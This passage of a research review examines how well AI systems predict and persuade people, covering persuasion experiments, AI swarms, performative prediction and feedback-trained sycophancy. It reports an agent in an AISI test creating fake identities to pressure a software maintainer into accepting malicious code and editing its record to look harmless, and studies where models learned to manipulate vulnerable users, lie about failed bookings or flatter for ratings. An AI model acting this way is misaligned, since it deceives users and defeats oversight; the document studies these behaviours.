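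Models are becoming fairly good at predicting how an intervention changes a group's average behaviour. On 15 experiments that Ye and colleagues kept out of its training, Chiron correctly predicted the direction of the effect 90.5% of the time, and its errors in predicting the size of the effect were at least 82% smaller than those of the general models it was compared with. In Park and colleagues' study, Opus 5.5 was good at telling which of five experiments had large effects and which had small ones, but even with interviews and surveys, it typically overestimated the effects by a factor of 4.9.

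Some of this success may come from memorization. Peng and colleagues found that their twins showed a strong "default effect", the tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a classic experiment but not in a new one. The classic result is widely published, so it was probably in the model's training data. Chiron's test experiments also came from published studies, which could have been in its training data too. However, the general models could also have been trained on those studies, and they did much worse.

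Predictions of how an intervention will affect one person are much harder to test. The gym can either send a member the email or not, so it can't see what that member would have done in the other case. Researchers can only compare groups of similar people, some of whom were randomly chosen to get the email. A company that can send millions of such emails can make the groups very narrow, but it still learns only the average response of people like the member.

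### What pooled and fresh data add

The second premise of the argument about control was that AI systems predict people better when they are copied, connected and updated. Millions of copies of a chatbot talk to people every day, so the company can pool far more records than any human adviser could collect, which could improve prediction. Recent information about the user, added in each conversation, could also help.

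Harari argued that pooling data to get full information on a billion people would produce much better algorithms than partial information on a million. A million people are already plenty for estimating simple averages, since a random sample of that size typically gets a percentage wrong by no more than about 0.05 points. A larger database helps more when a company wants to find people who closely resemble one user. Twenty yes-or-no facts can combine in about a million ways (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). If all the combinations were equally common, a database of a million people would contain about one person who matched the user on all twenty, and a database of a billion would contain about 950. The real advantage would be smaller, because models can also learn from people who match on fewer facts.

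Park and colleagues came closest to measuring how much pooling people's data improves predictions. An open-weight model given each person's interview and survey answers predicted 69.0% of their General Social Survey answers correctly. After training on other participants' records and answers to the same questions, it predicted 75.2% correctly. When the researchers trained and tested it with only demographic information about each person, it scored 62.2%, so other people's data helped most when combined with detailed information about the person.

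But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a larger pool. Each training run used about 840 people, and the researchers didn't compare it with a run that used more. Some of the improvement may have come from practice with the survey. The result also doesn't depend on having many copies of a model, since one computer with access to the records could do the same training.

None of these studies isolates the value of fresh data. That would require testing one model twice on the same people, with equal amounts of information from last week and from last year, and comparing the predictions. Freshness should matter most when circumstances change quickly, and much less for a stable trait such as extraversion. A rent payment missed last month is probably a better predictor of eviction than anything an interviewer recorded six years ago.

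More data about the same person may also improve predictions less than expected. When Park and colleagues deleted 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. So the second premise has some support on pooling, but no one has measured how much copying, connecting and updating add to prediction.

### Luck, missing facts and changes of mind

Sara McLanahan, one of the researchers behind the Fragile Families Challenge, said its poor results could mean either that luck plays a major role in people's lives or that social scientists' theories leave out important variables. She said it was too early to know which (Princeton SPIA, 2020).

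The difference affects how far prediction can improve. If the missing variables are facts that nobody recorded, such as a quarrel with a landlord or an uncle who helps with homework, systems that people confide in every day could learn some of them. Connecting systems would also help, by combining facts that separate organisations hold. But no amount of data about a family would let a system predict that a drunk driver will hit the mother's car.

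People also change their minds. Participants in Park and colleagues' study gave different answers to about one in five survey questions when asked again only two weeks later. Some had probably been careless, while others may have heard an argument or had an experience that changed their view. Predictions can also change what people do, since someone who hears a forecast may set out to prove it wrong.

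People face the same limits when they predict themselves. A student who is sure of becoming a lawyer can't foresee an illness next year or an inspiring music teacher next month, so an algorithm could predict the student's future badly and still do better than the student. Testing this would require comparing people's forecasts of their own behaviour, and a model's forecasts, with what those people later did, and none of these studies made that comparison.

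## How well AI systems persuade people

The third premise of the argument about control concerns persuading people rather than predicting them. Persuasion means changing what people believe or do by communicating with them.

### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

This definition covers a doctor's good advice as well as a swindler's pitch, so narrower terms are useful. Deception leads someone to a false belief. Manipulation works by bypassing a person's reasoning or exploiting its weaknesses. Coercion works by threatening to make the alternatives worse.

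Suppose a company uses a chatbot to keep customers from cancelling a photo-storage plan. Truthfully saying that the plan is cheaper than its rivals is ordinary persuasion, while falsely saying that the price will double tomorrow is deception. Repeating the offer at midnight to a tired customer who has already refused three times is manipulation, and threatening to delete the customer's photos is coercion.

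Advocacy is harder to tell from deception when a chatbot gives true but one-sided facts. Suppose a town is voting on a tram line, and a chatbot lists twenty benefits and no costs. This is ordinary advocacy if the page carries the tram campaign's name, because voters know to look elsewhere for the other side. But if voters take the chatbot for a neutral adviser, the same list deceives them by implying that the tram has few drawbacks. Checking each fact for accuracy would not reveal the deception.

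Whether the list is also manipulative depends on how it influences voters. Those who consider the twenty facts are reasoning from incomplete evidence, but those who give up weighing them and are impressed by how many there are have stopped reasoning about the tram. One useful test is whether the influence would survive if the person knew how it worked, but some manipulation passes this test, since many gamblers know how slot machines work and keep playing.

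Suppose a companion chatbot, designed to act as a friend or partner, tells a user who is about to cancel, "I'll be so lonely without you." From a human friend, this would be a real reason to stay, because the friend's loneliness matters. If the company wrote the line to protect its revenue and has no grounds for thinking the chatbot gets lonely, the line is deceptive and exploits the user's attachment. But appeals to affection aren't always manipulative. If the same chatbot reminds the user of a plan to phone a sister who would love to hear from them, it uses affection to support something the user already wanted to do.

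Most persuasion experiments don't separate these routes. They measure how far people's opinions move, whatever moved them.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, December 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, which involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

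The table shows how much several changes added to this effect.

| Change | Effect without it | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Picking the most promising reply (open-weight models) | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Picking the most promising reply (leading companies' models) | 9.8 | 0.6 |
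| Personal information about the user | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The software generated at least 12 replies at each turn and used the one that a second model, trained on earlier conversations, predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of a Llama model with only 8 billion weights from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Somebody without a large company's resources could therefore build a fairly persuasive chatbot. Training models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations made no clear difference.

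Factual claims mattered more than rhetorical technique. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and models told to appeal to people's moral values were less persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as they could. However, claims became less accurate as their number increased. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts and 78% of the time under other instructions.

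False claims may be a by-product of making many claims rather than what persuades people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make things up, it made slightly more inaccurate claims and was no more persuasive.

An update can change how persuasive a chatbot is for everyone who uses it, whether or not the developer intends it. The two versions of GPT-4o in these experiments were probably the same size and differed in their later training. In a direct comparison, the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, which is more than the 3.2 points that Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

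### Voters, champion debaters and canvassers

Opinions about famous politicians are harder to shift than opinions about policy. The Nature commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. One of the researchers told Science in Poland that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump. These shifts were about four times those measured for traditional adverts in 2016 and 2020. David Rand, another of the researchers, told Scientific American that a couple of points was "not a huge effect".

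The same approach moved voters by about ten points in Canada and Poland, according to Smithsonian Magazine, and by at least ten points on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs. Many voters had probably thought less about that measure than about Trump, so the chatbot could tell them more that was new. About a third of the effect on candidate preference remained a month later.

An average shift on such a scale doesn't show how many votes changed. A three-point shift could mean that everyone warmed slightly to a candidate and nobody changed sides, or that a few people changed their minds completely.

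*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against people who persuade competitively or professionally. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

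| Persuader | Average shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

Forty-three of the debaters received coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made more factual claims, but their gain in persuasiveness was so small that it could have been due to chance. No one in the first two experiments had an estimated persuasive effect above the AI's average.

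The AI's advantage came largely from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it went from making about 37 claims per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were poor at spotting false claims. Whether they felt lied to had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

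Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About a seventh of the AI's effect remained, so some of it seems to be durable. In the 2025 experiments, effects shrank by roughly 60% in the first month. If they kept shrinking at that rate, practically nothing would be left after ten months.

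### Does tailoring a message help?

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger benefit from personal information than the 0.4 points in the table. In the study, 900 Americans held ten-minute written debates with either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

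When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than with a human opponent who lacked them. Leaving out ties, this means GPT-4 was the more persuasive of the two 64% of the time (1.81/2.81). Without the facts, GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than a human. Having the facts did not make human opponents more persuasive.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Only about 150 people debated GPT-4 when it had their personal information, and about 150 when it didn't, so the estimates are rough. The true figure behind the 81% estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 161%. If personal information made no difference, a gap as large as the one between the two GPT-4 groups would appear by chance about one time in 25. The British experiments, which had tens of thousands of participants, put the benefit of personal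 information between 0.2 and 0.6 points.

The design of the debates may also have made personal information unusually useful. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at a time, so choosing the right argument mattered more and it could not win by relying on many facts. They also assigned each participant a side at random, so what participants wrote revealed little about their real views. People in the British experiments, by contrast, could tell the chatbot why they disagreed, and a chatbot can adapt to objections as they come up even if it has no prior information about the user.

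Other studies disagree. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* found that people rated messages matched to their political ideology as more persuasive and were willing to give slightly more money to politicians who used them. But these ratings don't show whether the messages changed anyone's mind. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. This agrees with the British experiments on tailoring but not on interaction.

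On balance, knowing things about users in advance seems to make AI systems only slightly more persuasive so far. This fits the poor performance of digital twins on new questions, because a model that can barely predict how two people's answers will differ has little basis for choosing different arguments for them. It also weakens the case that pooled data will make AI systems more persuasive by helping them tailor arguments to each user. A company may gain more from finding one argument that works on most people and giving it to every copy of its model than from keeping a detailed file on each user.

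### From opinions to actions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which chatbots asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants who agreed with a petition still had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address to sign it. Compared with chats on a neutral topic, the conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

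Different strategies worked best for changing opinions and for getting people to sign a petition. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the signatures came mostly from people who already had. In an election, a chatbot might therefore have more effect by getting supporters to vote than by converting opponents.

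Getting people to act may not depend on champion debating skill, either. In the 2026 contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues also gave participants £1 that they could keep or donate to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. When the researchers gave participants another chance to donate about four and a half months later, the earlier conversations with the canvassers and the AI had no detectable effect.

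All these people were taking part in paid studies, and signing a petition or giving away a few pence takes little effort or money. The results are therefore weaker evidence of how well AI systems can influence decisions such as changing jobs or refusing a vaccine.

### One conversation and a whole population

A very persuasive chatbot will have little effect on an election if hardly anyone talks to it. A rough formula for the average shift across a population is

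average shift = people reached × share who engage × effect × share that lasts / population

Suppose a country has 10 million voters. A campaign texts half of them and invites them to talk to its chatbot. Separately, half the voters already use a popular AI assistant whose answers about the election slightly favor one side.

| | Campaign chatbot | Popular assistant |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 5 million | 5 million |
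| Share who discuss the election with it | 1% | 20% |
| Immediate effect | 10 points | 3 points |
| Share that lasts until election day | 40% | 40% |
| Average shift across all voters | 0.02 points | 0.12 points |

The effects and the lasting share are close to experimental results, but the other numbers are invented. On these assumptions, the assistant is less than a third as persuasive in each conversation but has six times the effect on the population. If a shift of one point moved 1% of voters from one side to the other, which is probably an overestimate, the assistant would change 12,000 votes. The margin would change by 24,000, because each switch also adds a vote to the other side. That is enough to decide a very close election, but it would make little difference in a landslide.

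Copying matters most here because it lets a model hold many conversations at once. A million conversations of 14 minutes each, the median length in the contest with debaters, would take human canvassers about 233,000 hours, or roughly 130 years of full-time work. Enough copies of a model could hold them all in one evening. The evidence therefore supports the third premise more strongly if it means that AI can hold a vastly larger number of persuasive conversations. Each conversation is persuasive too, but mainly because the model writes quickly, and a single copy can do that without being connected to others.

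Sceptics think the real numbers would be much smaller. Their strongest argument is that chatbots may struggle to hold people's attention. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that, outside a survey, people may be least likely to have the long, dense conversations that worked best. Most voters are busy and many find politics dull, so even the 1% in the table could be too high for a campaign's chatbot.

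People in an election also hear from the other side. In an experiment, one persuader has a participant's undivided attention, but a voter who talks to one party's chatbot may see the other party's adverts that evening or talk to its chatbot. If both sides are equally persuasive, their effects could largely cancel out.

These objections are stronger against the campaign's chatbot than against the assistant. According to the 2026 contest paper, hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics, so the companies that run them already have people's attention. An opposing campaign can't easily reply inside those conversations. A company could also influence both sides by deciding which positions its models will argue for. But regular use of a chatbot doesn't necessarily mean regular exposure to persuasion, since a user who wants help with a recipe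 isn't being persuaded of anything.

Distrust seems to protect people from AI persuasion less than one might hope. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia, but it still shifted their views. Studies so far have not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. In the GPT-4 debates, people who thought their opponent was an AI moved further towards its side, although they may have guessed that it was an AI because its arguments were good. However, people who already distrust chatbots are less likely to volunteer for such experiments, and distrust could grow if people came to see chatbots as salespeople.

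Because the effects fade quickly, repetition is important. An assistant that slightly pushes someone's opinion every week might keep it shifted, or people might stop responding after the first few pushes. These experiments don't show which would happen, because they measured the effects of brief conversations rather than a year of regular use.

### Crowds of AI personas

People are also influenced by how many others seem to agree, and an operator with many copies of a model can fake that agreement. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues call a group of AI agents used this way a malicious AI swarm in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in Science in 2026). The agents have lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal while varying what they say, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms.

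Older networks of fake accounts often revealed themselves by posting the same text at the same time. In a swarm of AI agents, one persona could be a retired nurse who mostly writes about gardening and another a student who jokes about football. Both could start posting doubts about the election authorities in the same month. The agents could share what they learned about each community, and the operator could update all of them when a better argument turned up.

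Fake agreement can mislead even a careful reader who reasons soundly, because it hides how many people are speaking. Suppose a reader thinks a local hospital is as likely as not to close, and treats each account reporting the closure as a witness who would be twice as likely to post if the story were true as if it were false. Ten independent witnesses would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, making the closure almost certain. If one operator runs all ten accounts, they count as one witness at most, and the probability should rise to two-thirds or less.

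Schroeder and colleagues also suggest that swarms could run millions of small tests to find the messages that work best. But measuring persuasion takes many people. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, a simple test needs about 14,000 people per message for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference. A million such tests, each comparing two messages with new participants, would take 28 billion people. A swarm could count likes and replies much faster, but these don't necessarily show that a post changed anyone's mind.

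Influence operations run by people have had little measurable success. When Russia's Internet Research Agency tried to influence Americans on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could remove the limits of cost and speed that held such operations back. AI-run operations might still reach only a few people, many of whom may already agree with the message.

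There is little field evidence of full AI swarms. In January 2026, UBC News' *AI swarms could hijack democracy* reported that they "remain theoretical" but that there were early warning signs. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) describes a simulation in which ten AI agents promoted an invented candidate to forty others and coordinated without human direction. Because the voters were all AI agents, the simulation doesn't show whether people would have believed the campaign.

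There is better evidence that real influence operations use some of the parts. *TeleTwin* (2026), a paper on detecting influence campaigns, says that researchers have documented networks of fake accounts powered by language models. Graphika, a company that investigates online influence, reported that accounts it linked to the Chinese state published AI-generated articles in English and Tibetan attacking candidates in a Tibetan exile election. Schroeder and colleagues also point to Pravda, a pro-Kremlin network that duplicates articles across hundreds of websites with few human visitors. The articles may be meant for the software that collects training text for AI models. If so, the network's operators are trying to get their stories into a future model's weights, and every copy of that model could then repeat them.

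### An agent that invented its own supporters

In 2026, an AI agent used false personas on a real person without being told to deceive anyone. In a lecture that November, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said that when people were an obstacle to the agent, it created "sock puppets", fake accounts that pose as independent people, to pressure them. Field (2026) reported the lecture in *'Sock puppets'* for Forbes Australia.

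*Incident Report*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test in which AISI gave several models a difficult cybersecurity challenge and internet access, and switched off some of their safeguards. One agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to add malicious code to a public software project. The maintainers of such projects, who may be volunteers or staff, review proposed changes, so the agent researched them and created several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

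The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm outside the test. Field writes that the agent also hacked the maintainer's email, a detail that is not in AISI's post.

AISI reviewed 122 runs and found that agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in ten of them. It warns that the test conditions partly enabled this behaviour, and that it can't be sure when the agents understood their actions were real. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its limits. But agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

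The case is evidence that an agent can try to manipulate people in pursuit of an unrelated goal, but not that it is good at doing so. Some of the agents also worked together, although AISI had not set them up to do so. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. This was possible because the agents could all read and write on the same public website.

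## What happens when systems learn from the people they influence

The persuasion experiments used models that stayed the same from one participant to the next. But a company can record how people respond to its system, update the system on those responses and release the new version to the same people. The data for each update then partly reflect what the previous version did.

Suppose a video site's software shows a few cookery videos, and some people watch them. The next version shows more, so people watch more, and the version after that learns that people like cookery. This can happen without anyone at the site meaning to turn users into cookery fans, as long as the software favours whatever got a response last time.

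### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) model this loop mathematically in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Suppose the video site predicts how many minutes a day its average user will spend on cookery, and displays cookery more prominently when the prediction is higher:

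minutes watched = 10 + 0.5 × prediction

The site first predicts 0 minutes, and people watch for 10. It retrains on that result and predicts 10, so people watch for 15. The next predictions are 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and each round halves the remaining distance to 20. A prediction of 20 comes true, because people then watch for 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 minutes, so further retraining changes nothing.

The 0.5 is the influence factor. With a factor of 0.9, viewing would settle at 100 minutes. With a factor of 1.5, the predictions would rise from 10 to 25, 47.5 and 81.25 minutes, each increase 1.5 times the last, until people had no more time in the day to watch.

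Predictions can also change people's behavior in ways that make the predictions wrong. Suppose a traffic app's forecast drives people away from a road, so that the delay is 10 minutes minus 1.5 times the forecast, and never below 0. If the app forecasts no delay, everyone takes the road and the delay is 10 minutes. If the app is retrained on that result and forecasts 10 minutes, everyone avoids the road and there is no delay. A forecast of 4 minutes would be correct, but retraining keeps moving the forecast between 0 and 10.

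Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most that the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The error that training minimises has a minimum curvature γ, which measures how firmly the data determine one best model, and β limits how fast the error's slope can change as the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. To guarantee convergence, the model's influence on people must therefore be weak compared with how firmly the data determine the best model. When ε is γ/β or more, retraining can fail to converge. For the video site, if training minimises the squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the influence factor has to be below 1.

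### Why a stable prediction need not be a good one

The site's prediction of 20 minutes is perfectly accurate, but that doesn't make 20 minutes of cookery better for anyone than 10.

A stable model may not be the most accurate one available. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic applies to viewers. Suppose half of a site's users would choose comedy over drama 70% of the time, and the other half 30% of the time. For every 10 points a prediction is above or below 50%, the user's real chance of choosing comedy moves 2 points in the same direction. For the comedy fans, retraining settles on a prediction of 75%, which is exactly right (70 + 0.2 × 25 = 75).

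The model with the smallest average squared error predicts 83% for them, although their real chance is then only about 77%. The exaggerated prediction makes people more predictable, which reduces the error to 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model. If μ is how far people lean from 50% before any prediction, the stable model predicts a lean of μ/(1 − ε) and the most accurate model predicts a lean of μ/(1 − 2ε).

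The two models are close together when influence is weak, but retraining can do much worse when influence is stronger. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining converges on the model with the largest error.

### Measuring how far a firm can steer people

A firm can therefore improve its predictions by learning what people are like or by making them easier to predict. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure how much room it has to do the second:

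P = the maximum, over the firm's possible actions f, of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u)

Here z(u) is what user u does now, and z_f(u) is what u would do if the firm took action f. If the video site can choose among three new rankings that would change people's daily viewing by an average of 2, 5 or 9 minutes, its performative power over viewing time is 9 minutes. The measure doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) applies it to a platform whose traffic forecasts change where people drive, which could relieve or cause traffic jams.

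Hardt and colleagues proved that steering can reduce a firm's error by at most 4LP compared with ordinary training on past data, where L measures how fast the error changes with the data and P is the firm's power. A firm with little power therefore has little to gain from steering. In their model of a market, the amount people will change their behaviour is limited by how much more the service is worth to them than the alternatives. Personalisation increases a monopoly's power, while competition between two firms with interchangeable services can reduce it to zero. Chatbots are less interchangeable if one of them holds years of notes about its user.

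The measure is practical for some services. An investigator can get a minimum figure for a site's power by looking at how people's choices change when the site swaps its top two items. A chatbot would be harder to study because the company can change its answers in countless ways.

### When people's wants change too

Many AI developers try to make systems do what people want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that a system can also score well on this by changing what people want. In their example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. If training rewards the assistant for her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about health works better than keeping her to the diet, which leaves her eating badly but truly satisfied.

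In another example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob doesn't want this at first, so the first step scores −100. Once converted, he loves such material, so each later step scores +100, and the AI's total is positive by the third step. Asking Bob again wouldn't expose the problem, because he would now request more conspiracy theories, and a company that retrained the AI on his answer would keep him a believer.

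Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for whose wishes should count and give a counterexample to each. Several of the counterexamples involve Derek, a hypothetical man whose great ambition is to be a poet but who would hate being one.

| The AI should satisfy what the person | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Wants at each moment | It converts Bob, whose later approval outweighs his first objection |
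| Wants at the end | It converts Bob even if there is only one step, because only the converted Bob judges it |
| Wanted at the start | It pushes Derek into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes |
| Would have come to want without the AI | Derek would have kept his ambition, so it still pushes him |
| Wants at each moment, provided that the AI doesn't alter how those wants develop | A therapy chatbot couldn't help anyone give up a harmful belief sooner |
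| Wants now, ignoring the future | It offers clickbait, which pleases people today and disappoints them later |
| Would want if well informed and thinking clearly | Somebody must decide what that is, and if they choose Derek's ambition, it pushes him into a life he hates |
| Would prefer to inaction in every possible state of mind | A child who hates music lessons but would come to love them gets none |

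The child and Bob could have the same scores, since both object beforehand and are glad afterwards. Most people would approve of the child's music lessons but not of Bob's conspiracy theories. The scores don't distinguish the two cases, so the designers have to make that judgement themselves.

Planning further ahead doesn't remove the problem either. An AI that plans only one step ahead can't work on changing someone over a long period, but it will choose clickbait. An AI that plans further ahead can account for clickbait driving people away, which is one reason YouTube explored longer horizons, but it also has time to benefit from converting Bob. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do so.

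### Models that learned whom to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the loop on a small Llama model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies with the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training made well-rated replies more likely, and the updated model then talked to more simulated users.

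When all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, the model began behaving badly within a few rounds. In therapy-style chats, it encouraged people to take drugs or steal if they wanted to. When a booking failed, it told the customer the booking had succeeded, because admitting the error earned bad ratings.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving the others proper advice. Some of the descriptions hinted that the user was gullible, but the targeting also appeared without that hint. A company checking average behaviour could easily overlook this targeting. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

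Later work by Zhang, Xie and colleagues, *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026), shows that the harm spreads differently when a model can't tell users apart. They trained a small Qwen model on the emotional reactions of simulated users and varied the share who secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and others vote on who was at fault.

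Before this training, the model cleared about 34% of the posters whom the forum had blamed. That figure rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for each 10-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training, and it didn't change when training included none. The model could still distinguish posters the forum had blamed from those it had cleared as well as before, but it became more likely to clear both. Asking for honesty helped only slightly. Averaged over the runs with validation-seekers, the rise was 11 points for blamed posters who asked to be told if they were wrong and 13 points for those who made no such request.

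When Zhang and colleagues let the model see each user's goal during training, it mostly adjusted its verdicts to that goal. It cleared users who wanted validation at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with other users.

A system's knowledge of its users may therefore determine which of them it harms. In the large British experiments, personal information did little to make models more persuasive, but those models hadn't learned from thousands of reactions which users would reward which treatment. A chatbot could use its stored notes about people to target them. But both training experiments used small models and simulated users, so neither shows how often this happens in commercial products.

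### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models with about 8 billion weights each to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different personalities, who compared two messages and said which they preferred and why. Training taught the models to write more like the preferred messages and, in the version shown here, to predict the audience's reasons. GPT-4o then checked new messages for false or misleading content.

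| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained self | Misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, comes from social media, where Qwen's rate rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Most messages passed the check even after training. Some failures were small but clear. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, a detail missing from the product description, and one post raised the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80.

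The models became more misleading in five of the six cases, although they were instructed to be truthful. More misleading content didn't always accompany more wins. Llama won more often on social media while spreading less disinformation, and Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in wins. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). However, the models learned from an artificial audience, and El and Zou didn't repeat the loop over many rounds.

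### Hearts on Meta AI

Meta has run such a feedback loop with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would get a heart from the user. They then trained a larger Llama model using these predictions, helpfulness and safety as its three rewards.

In a live test, giving users' heart reactions a small weight in training raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. Users put hearts on only about 0.1% of messages, so the 28% increase means roughly one extra heart for every 3,600 messages. The chatbot's tone became more "bubbly", and its helpfulness and safety scores fell. Users rarely reward a refusal, even a proper one. When Han and colleagues gave hearts too much weight, the model learned to end its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!", because people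 often give a heart as they leave.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please and agree sycophancy.

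The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also saw memory worsen the sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

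The update went through four kinds of check:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behaviour | Generally good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Focused mostly on harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some said the model felt "slightly off", mainly in tone and style |

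OpenAI had to choose between the good numbers and the testers' unease, and it released the update. It later called this "the wrong call".

The user trial was a poor check on this fault because users' approval had helped train the model and then helped decide whether to release it. If people tend to give a thumbs-up to flattery, they will probably also prefer a flattering version in a trial, so the trial repeats the error. The expert testers were useful because they judged the model by something other than whether they enjoyed its answers.

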